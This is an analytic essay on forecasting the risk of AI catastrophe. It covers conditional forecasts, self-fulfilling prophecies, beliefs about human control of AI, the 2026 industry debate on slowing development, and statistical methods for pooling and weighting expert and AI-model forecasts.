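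The interviewer also asked about responses separately from risk. He asked the experts to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe AI would otherwise have caused, and to say what the community had done. Even someone who expects failure can answer this. Most answers concerned technical solutions, a stronger safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more basic science of AI.

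### The word "unimpeded"

One clause in a survey question can remove respondents' forecasts of government action from their answers. For their March 2026 poll at Harvard, Kestin and Soares reused the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". If we treat this as a weak response, Leila would answer 12% to the original question and Bruno 33%, but both would answer 40% to the Harvard one. They disagree about governments, which the original question would make look like a disagreement about AI and the Harvard question would hide.

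The clause covers only external intervention. Respondents still had to guess whether companies would restrain themselves.

Before the event, the 89 people who completed both polls gave a median answer in the 40–60% range and a mean of about 50%. Afterwards, the median had risen to the 60–80% range and the mean to about 57%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

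The added clause can explain only part of this difference. Suppose an attendee answered 50% to the Harvard question and believed that intervention would remove the risk completely. She would answer 5% to the original question only if she thought intervention was 90% likely. If she thought intervention would still leave a 5% risk, she would have to be certain that intervention would happen.

The makeup of the audience probably matters more. They had chosen to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About half of the 89 respondents worked outside academia and another 15% had retired, so few of them were comparable to the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares also point out that their respondents chose from seven ranges instead of writing down a number, and that the surveys were more than two years apart, during which AI advanced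 a great deal.

If a random half of the audience had been asked the question without the clause, the difference between the two halves' estimates would have shown how much attendees expected external intervention to reduce the risk. The clause cannot explain why newcomers' estimates rose during the event, because the question was worded the same both times.

### Forecasts that change what happens

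Predicting that a bank will fail can make it fail, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a sound bank that collapses because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that makes people behave in a way that brings about what they believed. He thought war could start this way too, when two countries that consider it inevitable arm against each other and the build-up helps to cause it.

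A race between AI companies could result from their beliefs about each other. If every company believes that its rivals will never slow down, none of them slows down, and each sees its belief confirmed.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets a stricter test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief has to cause the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Some of the people involved must also wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to do so, but they know this is why they do it, so it is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

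By this test, the AI race may not qualify. A company might race even if it expected its rivals to slow down, since it could then get further ahead. Its belief about its rivals would be an excuse for racing rather than a cause. And an executive who says "we would stop if they stopped" understands the situation quite well. Biggs adds that self-fulfilling prophecies are very hard to distinguish from accurate beliefs, because some enemies really are aggressive and some banks really are insolvent. The best way to distinguish them is to change people's beliefs at random and see whether the outcome changes, as researchers do in placebo trials, but nobody can do this with governments and AI companies.

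A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Suppose Bruno publishes his forecast of 33%, and each percentage point in a published forecast raises the chance of a strong response by 1.5 points. That chance rises from 20% to about 70%, and the risk falls to about 16%, so his forecast, which was correct before he published it, is now too high.

He could look for a number f that would still be correct after publication. In percentage points, it has to satisfy

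f = 40 − 0.35 × (20 + 1.5f),

which gives f ≈ 22. If Bruno publishes 22%, the chance of a strong response rises to about 53%, and the risk really is about 22%.

A published forecast of catastrophe could raise the risk by persuading officials that nothing will help, and the forecaster would then have helped make the prediction come true. If many experts warn of a catastrophe and none happens, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent it.

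Conditional forecasts mostly avoid this problem. Publishing a forecast of 5% risk after a strong response and 40% after a weak one may change which response occurs, but it doesn't necessarily change the risk after either one.

### Can people forecast their own choices?

Unlike Bruno, who has no say in how governments respond, the head of an AI company has considerable say in how that company responds, so an executive's P(doom) is partly a prediction of the executive's own decisions. One example is the 10–25% estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, quote it from a list on Wikipedia and note that it includes the risk from deliberate misuse.

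The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people who are deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for "things which are under his control".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, used an argument about bets to defend the claim that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deciding among them. Suppose an executive can either delay a new AI system or release it, and prefers to delay. If she is offered a bet that pays $100 if she delays, she should be willing to pay any price up to $100, because she can buy the bet and then delay. If the price she would pay measures her probability of delaying, she must be certain that she will delay. Releasing the system is then no longer a real possibility for her, so she has nothing left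 to decide.

The price a person puts on a bet about her own action reflects what she wants to do, not her evidence about what she will do. As Rabinowicz (2002) summarizes the point in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, whether people accept such a bet depends on the payoff and how much they like the action, not on the odds. Levi thought one could consistently have probabilities for one's own choices, but that they were useless for making the decision. He also accepted that people can predict their behaviour when they are not deliberating about it or do not control it.

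In the main reply, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices, including their past behaviour and present inclinations. A rational person need not be certain that she will act rationally. Being certain that she won't do something also doesn't make her unable to do it, so she can still compare it with the alternatives.

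Hájek also argues that if people cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, they cannot assign them to events that depend on the choice either. In his example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going, he may not assign one to her worrying. By the same reasoning, an executive deciding whether to release a dangerous system could not have a P(doom) until she had decided. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

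In practice, the executive can avoid the dispute by giving conditional forecasts, one for delay and one for release, because Levi objects to her assigning unconditional probabilities to her own options. His objection also does not apply to researchers who forecast what governments will do. But the word "we" can blur the difference between other people's choices and one's own. A minister who says "we won't regulate AI in time" might be predicting what other politicians will do, or might have decided not to try.

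The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, separates its predictions from its plans. Its scenario *AI 2027* described what the group expected to happen. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list rather than another prediction.

### What an intervention is worth

Leila's forecast is much lower than Bruno's, but the two may have equally good reasons to act. If a campaign makes a strong response 10 percentage points more likely, it reduces the risk by

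0.10 × (40% − 5%) = 3.5 percentage points.

Leila's forecast falls from 12% to 8.5%, and Bruno's falls from 33% to 29.5%. A campaign that adds only 1 point to the chance of a strong response would lower each forecast by 0.35 points. Calculating these reductions doesn't require their original P(doom).

But the same campaign may not add the same number of percentage points for every expert. Raising the chance that governments act from 2% to 12% is probably harder than raising it from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead that a campaign doubles the odds of a strong response. A third expert, Sven, shares the others' conditional forecasts but thinks a strong response is only 2% likely. The table compares what two campaigns and a research project would be worth to each expert. The research project produces a safeguard that works even if governments and most companies do nothing, cutting the risk after a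 weak response from 40% to 20%.

| | Leila | Bruno | Sven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strong response | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| P(doom) | 12% | 33% | 39.3% |
| Reduction if a campaign adds 10 points to that chance | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Reduction if a campaign doubles the odds | 3.1 points | 4.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Reduction if research halves the risk after a weak response | 4 points | 16 points | 19.6 points |

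Sven has the highest P(doom), the least reason to join the campaign that doubles the odds, and the most reason to do the research. He could justify giving up altogether only if he also thought the research could not succeed. A high P(doom) can therefore go with urgency or resignation, depending on what the forecaster thinks people can still change.

The interventions also affect each other's value. Once the safeguard exists, a strong response lowers the risk by 15 points instead of 35, so making that response 10 points more likely lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points instead of 3.5.

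By similar logic, Greenblatt concludes that efforts should go mainly towards Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, although Plan A carries by far the lowest risk. Even a plan that would make the world much safer is a poor thing to work on if the work hardly makes it more likely.

These calculations assume that the 5% and 40% describe what a response would cause. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead because strong responses tend to come when the danger is obvious. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. A strong response cuts the risk from 60% to 20% if AI is dangerous, and from 4% to 1% if it is fairly safe. People respond strongly in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the fairly safe ones. The risk is then about 18% given a strong response and 10% given a weak one. Someone comparing these forecasts would think that strong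 responses do harm, although they reduce the risk in both cases.

### Strategies and Polak's four positions

Advocates of different strategies often disagree about one or both of Polak's questions, where the world is heading and whether people can change it.

MIRI writes that "human extinction is the default outcome" if governments do not halt development, but also that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe. It has studied the technical problem for two decades and thinks researchers are nowhere near able to give a superintelligence the right goals, so it puts its hopes in governments.

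Others expect more from technical work. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects and better information security, "any and all of which can improve our odds of success". This is a modest form of influence optimism, since each measure only has to help a little. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for slower development on the basic ground that safety research takes time.

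Some advocates of faster development are optimists in both senses. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cost lives, and that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Guillaume Verdon, who helped found effective accelerationism while writing as Beff Jezos, was just as hopeful about where technology leads but put less weight on human control. In 2022 he and a co-author told readers they could not stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. In Polak's terms this is essence optimism with influence pessimism, although urging people to accelerate makes sense only if their efforts affect the speed.

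Few experts defend complete resignation in public, perhaps because people who think nothing will help seldom write about strategy. Yudkowsky came close in an April 2022 post, where he called survival unattainable and proposed helping humanity to "die with slightly more dignity". But he published it on April Fool's Day and still recommended work that would improve the odds even slightly. By 2025 he was campaigning with Soares for an international halt. He estimated the risk as very high both times, so a change in P(doom) can hardly explain the change in emphasis.

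Experts who share a forecast of AI progress can also favor opposite strategies because they disagree about whether AI systems can be controlled. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three doctrines. Followers of the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines both expect superintelligence soon, probably after AI takes over AI research. The dominance camp sees a reason to race, because it thinks the makers of superintelligence can control it and that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. Followers of the extinction doctrine expect the makers to lose control and everyone to lose as a result, which is a reason to stop. Followers of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the economy or the balance of power, so they don't find either argument very persuasive.

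Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and for the AI company Conjecture. They read what experts said and did not measure how common each doctrine is. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Amodei calls AI inevitable but still wants to slow it down. In January 2026, he described humanity's encounter with powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Quartz (2026) reported that two of his colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, had called for a mechanism to let governments and leading developers slow or pause development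 together. On 12 September, Amodei himself called for developers to pace the most advanced AI.

These statements are consistent if he thinks that powerful AI will arrive whatever people do, but that people can influence when it arrives and how well they prepare. An interviewer who asked only whether AI is inevitable would miss the second belief.

Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction, as Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The disagreements that followed were largely about who can slow AI down.

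A company can take some steps alone. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and said the company did not need to wait for legislation before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know they only wanted rules that favoured themselves.

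Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Amodei had written that they would need an exemption to coordinate their pace. Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They allege harm to paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). If the suit makes executives warier of talking to one another, then publicly expressing confidence in coordination will have made it harder to achieve.

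Competition with China limits what American companies and governments can do even if they agree. Sacks argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects there would otherwise pull ahead. But he thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

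Amodei also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He and Sacks therefore disagree more about how much China limits the options than about whether it does.

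Other critics doubt that there is much reason to slow down. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no real cause for concern, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". As with the halt in the AAAI survey, someone could oppose a slowdown for these reasons and still believe that governments could easily enforce one.

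### Do people act on fear or on efficacy?

If resignation keeps people from acting, whether they believe action will work should predict their behaviour better than whether they believe they are in danger. Health psychologists have tested this many times, usually in areas such as exercise, diet or screening.

In a 2000 meta-analysis, Sarah Milne, Paschal Sheeran and Sheina Orbell found that people's intention to protect their health correlated at 0.33 with self-efficacy, 0.16 with how vulnerable they felt and 0.10 with how severe they thought the threat was. These correlations don't show that self-efficacy causes the intention, since people who already exercise may feel capable because they have done it.

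Experiments give stronger evidence. Researchers usually report their results as d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton found that experiments that made people feel more at risk changed behaviour by d = 0.23. A 2016 meta-analysis by Sheeran and other colleagues found that experiments that raised self-efficacy changed it by d = 0.47. If we pick one person from each group at random, the treated person behaves more healthily in about 56 pairs out of 100 when d is 0.23, and in about 63 when d is 0.47. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses covered different experiments, some of which may have changed people's beliefs more than others did.

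Both beliefs seem to matter, but efficacy seems to matter more. Research on climate change suggests something similar. A 2019 meta-analysis by Anne van Valkengoed and Linda Steg combined 106 studies of how people prepare for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves. Self-efficacy and the belief that preparations work were among the strongest predictors of action, along with negative emotions and what other people do.

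Frightening messages can motivate people even without offering a remedy. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed experiments with such messages and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 if the message also told people that they could do what it recommended or that doing so would help, and 0.21 if it did not. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. On this evidence, an expert who publishes a high P(doom) without suggesting a remedy will probably motivate people less than one who suggests a remedy, but is unlikely to paralyse them.

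Regulating an industry, unlike taking up exercise, is beyond one person's control, so collective efficacy, the belief that one's group can succeed, is probably more relevant to AI than self-efficacy. In a 2008 meta-analysis of protests and other collective action, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears found a correlation of 0.34 between this belief and taking part, or wanting to. The correlation is similar in size to those for self-efficacy in health research, although taking part may also make people more confident in their group.

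No study seems to have compared these beliefs as predictors of what AI experts do about risk. The Harvard event was a good opportunity to compare them among the public, but Kestin and Soares did not ask attendees whether they thought anyone could reduce the risk, or follow up on what they did about it. They found that the share of respondents who wanted the world to treat AI extinction risk as a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, while the average risk estimate rose by six points.

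## What control beliefs mean for combining forecasts

Experts' risk estimates differ so widely that officials and journalists often quote a group's average or median. Pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one, removes much of the error that differs from person to person but not the error that the whole group shares. If most members of a panel have too much or too little faith in human control of AI, their pooled forecast will be wrong in the same direction as their individual forecasts.

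### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 100 people measure the length of a room with their own tape measures. Some of their readings are slightly too high and others slightly too low, so the average is closer to the truth than most of the readings. But if every tape came from a factory that printed the centimetres too close together, the average would be too high, and adding another thousand people with the same tapes would not correct it.

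To put a number on this, suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The panel is therefore as accurate as a panel of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. For 100 forecasters and r = 0.2, this effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. However many people join, it can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 in this case. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, observed that such upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

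| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.2 between forecasters' errors greatly limits the benefit of averaging, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. That shared part accounts for a fifth of each person's error variance, so even an infinitely large panel would have a typical error about 45% as large as a single member's (the square root of 0.2).

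Economists' errors are much more strongly correlated than that. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) examined a US survey of professional forecasters that has run since 1968 and found that errors correlated at about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. By the formula, a typical round of 40 forecasters is equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.6 on inflation. Diebold and colleagues found that the first five to ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of averaging.

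Some of those shared errors were unavoidable, since an oil crisis or a pandemic surprises every economist at once. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that forecasters share a mistaken belief. Nobody can calculate r for P(doom), because that requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so any estimate of the effective number of independent forecasters on an AI catastrophe panel is a guess.

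Experts' forecasts may not be very independent. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, point out that experts in a field often have similar training and see the same data. In their mathematical model, agreement between experts depends above all on how closely the pieces of information they use are correlated with one another. Two AI researchers might read different papers and still reach the same conclusion because those papers tested the same few models.

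### 241 models that agree

Close agreement can make a forecast look more reliable than it is. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models'.

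The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people with different backgrounds, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably included published results of surveys on this question, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that their answers are not independent judgments. If their errors correlated at 0.9, an invented figure, all 241 models together would be only as informative as 1.1 independent forecasters.

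Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones. Newer models' training data may include more about what AI can do, or it may just overlap more. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. The models therefore don't all repeat a single number, but this pattern doesn't show which estimates are more accurate.

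The models agreed about control too. When asked to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options, they picked loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers. The question told them to assume that the catastrophe had happened, so this result doesn't show that they consider AI uncontrollable. It also doesn't amount to 241 separate judgments that loss of control is the main danger.

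### Who is on the panel

Control beliefs could shift a panel's forecast even if they explain little of the disagreement among its members. Suppose, for illustration, that each standard deviation of belief in human control of AI lowers a person's log-odds of catastrophe by 0.5. Nobody has measured this effect. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2.

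Suppose a reference group, such as all AI researchers, would put the risk at 10%. A panel whose average belief in control is one standard deviation stronger would report about 6.3% (log-odds of −2.7), and a panel one standard deviation below the reference group would report 15.5%. Both panels may have read the same evidence, and recruiting more people of the same kind to each would not bring their forecasts closer.

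An effect of 0.5 would barely show up in a survey. Half the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a risk of 5% or less, and about 95% gave 70% or less. If their log-odds were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 2.3. The effect in the example would then mean a correlation of about 0.2 between control beliefs and log-odds, so control beliefs would account for about 5% of the variation between individuals. The panel's forecast would still fall by more than a third, because averaging cancels most of the differences between members but not the difference between the panel and the reference group. Once a panel had more than about 20 members, this difference would exceed the typical random error in the panel's average.

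The example doesn't show which panel is right, since the stronger belief in control may be justified.

Real panels often attract people with particular views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Nobody measured their control beliefs, but a panel recruited this way doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

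### Two ways to average

The choice of pooling rule can matter as much as the choice of panel. In the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, the groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Their plain average is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds is found by multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The two rules differ by a factor of six.

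The plain average makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right model of the world and we have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. The lower forecast hardly affects the average, which would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00% if the sceptics cut their forecast a hundredfold.

The geometric mean makes sense if both forecasters are judging the same evidence and are equally likely to put the odds too high or too low by any given factor. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as one from 1% to 10%. If the sceptics cut their forecast a hundredfold, the result would fall tenfold, to 0.17%. A single answer of 0% would reduce the result to zero, which is awkward because some researchers in the 2023 survey gave that answer. Conveniently, if everyone doubles their odds after the same news, the pooled odds double as well,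 which isn't true of the plain average.

Neither the plain average nor the geometric mean removes a bias that both groups share. Suppose both groups' faith in control were one standard deviation too high, with the same invented effect as before. Correcting both would raise the plain average from 10% to about 15%, and the geometric mean from 1.7% to 2.8%. The uncorrected results would be too low, and no one could tell from the forecasts alone.

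Both rules also produce a result between the forecasts, which can be wrong if the forecasters have different evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, considers two experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, a compromise is reasonable, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 17%. But if both would have said 50% without their evidence, and each lowered the estimate because of independent evidence, combining that evidence gives 4.2%.

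That result depends heavily on the starting point. If both experts would have said 1% without their evidence, each has found strong reasons for concern, and the same two forecasts combine to 81%. An analyst therefore needs to know where the experts started to combine their evidence correctly, and a general belief about whether people cope with new dangers might help set that starting point.

### Recruiting a mixed panel

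One remedy is to recruit people with different control beliefs. According to Broomell and Budescu, Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation between group members' judgments can help more than adding the most accurate candidate.

Suppose an organiser has one forecaster and wants to add a second. Adding an equally accurate forecaster whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8 would reduce the error variance of the average forecast by 10%. Adding one whose typical error is 20% larger, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would reduce it by 39%. A panel of machine-learning researchers might therefore gain more from adding a historian of arms control than from adding another machine-learning researcher.

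The organiser's choice of how many people of each kind to invite partly determines the combined forecast. In the earlier illustration, suppose 80% of a panel are one standard deviation above the reference group in their belief in control and 20% are one standard deviation below. Averaging their log-odds gives 7.6%, and reversing the proportions gives 13%. An even split gives 10%, but it is fair only if the truth lies halfway between the two kinds of members. A panel on vaccine safety, for example, would not need to draw half its members from people who distrust vaccines.

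The organiser would also need to choose which control belief to balance. Maren and Tobias are both pessimistic about control, but Maren thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, while Tobias thinks nobody can control the race between companies. A panel could balance people's views on whether AI systems can be controlled and still consist entirely of people who trust governments.

### Pooling the parts of a forecast

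Another remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts and pool each part separately. AI researchers could estimate the chance of catastrophe after a strong political response and after a weak one, and political specialists could estimate how likely each response is. If the researchers' pooled answers were 5% and 40%, and the specialists gave a strong response a 50% chance, the overall risk would be 22.5%. Readers who disagreed with the specialists could then substitute their own probability of a strong response and keep the researchers' estimates.

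Pooling experts' answers to each part of a forecast doesn't generally give the same result as pooling their final forecasts. Ines thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely and not very dangerous, while Walter thinks it is likely and very dangerous. Their P(doom) figures are 3% and 60%, which average about 31%. Averaging their answers part by part gives a 45% chance of fast takeoff, a 45% chance of disaster if takeoff is fast and a 10.5% chance if it is slow, for a total of 26%. The total is lower because averaging each part separately ignores that Walter gave the high estimates for both fast takeoff and the danger it poses. If a single belief about control lies behind all of Walter's answers, they are right or wrong together, and treating them as separate judgments understates the risk that he is right.

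The more familiar objection to conditional forecasts is that they don't reveal causes, since governments tend to respond most strongly when the danger is obvious. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a possible solution in which forecasters make a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for AI forecasters. To test whether AI can do this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

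The objection matters a great deal for choosing an intervention but less for estimating total risk, because the parts of a forecast add up correctly whether or not the response causes the change in risk. But the parts have to describe the same situations. If the political specialists imagine a law that passes quietly and the AI researchers imagine one that passes after a frightening accident, multiplying their answers gives a meaningless number.

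### Adjusting for control beliefs

An analyst could instead measure panelists' control beliefs, estimate how strongly those beliefs correlate with P(doom), and calculate what the panel would have forecast if its control beliefs had been typical of some reference group. In the earlier illustration, this would adjust the forecast from 6.3% back to 10%. Nobody seems to have tried this with forecasts of AI risk.

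Adjusting forecasts for beliefs about control throws away information if those beliefs rest on evidence. Suppose 20 researchers all start with a P(doom) of 10%. Half of them then read convincing test results showing that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. They double their odds, which raises their P(doom) to 18%, and they also lose some confidence in control. An analyst who didn't know about the test results would see that people with less confidence in control give higher forecasts. If the analyst then adjusted the readers' forecasts to match the others' level of confidence, that would bring them back to 10% and discard the evidence from the tests.

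Adjusting for locus of control would be safer, because evidence about AI should hardly affect it. But its relationship with P(doom) is probably weak, and a small survey can't measure a weak relationship precisely. If Field's 111 respondents had shown an effect of 0.5, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. The corrected forecast could then be anywhere from about 7% to nearly 15%.

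### Weighting people by their accuracy

The last remedy gives more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate, on the theory that harmful biases would have made those forecasts less accurate. It doesn't require asking forecasters about control.

Forecasters' accuracy tends to persist. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews the evidence from forecasting tournaments. When researchers randomly split 515 forecasters' questions into two sets, accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.75. Forecasters' ranks correlated at about 0.4 from one season to the next. In Tetlock's earlier research, people whose probabilities matched the outcomes on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones (r = 0.53). The correlation between questions inside and outside their specialty was 0.39.

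Selecting good forecasters can also work better than enlarging the crowd, because a larger crowd doesn't help if most of the new members are worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best AI forecasting programs almost matched a team of professional forecasters, scoring 0.26 points per question below them, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12 points below.

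AI progress suits such scores because many questions about it have now been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with a further 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

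| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2022 tournament | Superforecasters 2.3%, domain experts 8.6% | Happened |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | The 421 participants in Epoch AI's analysis | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | The same 421 | 62% | 82% |
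| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | The same 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem in 2025 | The same 421 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, as reported by Todd | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, as reported by Todd | About 2054 | September 2026 |

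On the four tests in the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is only limited support for giving experts much more weight, because the tests all came out the same way for much the same reason. AI in general improved faster than people expected. The effective number of questions, like that of forecasters, is smaller than the count when they are correlated. If the tests were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if they amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

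The scores also mostly concern how fast AI improves, whereas P(doom) also depends on how people respond. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their forecasts of long-term risks. Weighting the 2022 participants by accuracy would therefore hardly change their pooled estimate of the risk from AI. Nor would it correct an error that accurate and inaccurate forecasters share.

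Questions about how people react would test control beliefs more directly, but few exist. In Epoch AI's analysis, participants overestimated how worried the public would become about AI. Some had also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. In both cases, participants overestimated how strongly people would respond to AI's dangers. Two examples are not enough to establish a pattern, but the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could add more questions of this kind. The organisers say in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that they are keen to identify the panelists who predicted AI progress best and find out what those panelists believe about other topics.

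When nobody can check an outcome, organisers sometimes score forecasters by how close they are to the group's average. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of 175 forecasters in which such scores correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on other questions. These scores would be a poor way to weight forecasts of P(doom), because if a panel overestimated how well AI can be controlled, the members who shared that belief would be closest to the average and receive the most weight.

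### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be 1/6 certain of rolling a star and 2/6 certain of not rolling one, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Someone who was given only that number couldn't tell that you have never seen half the die.

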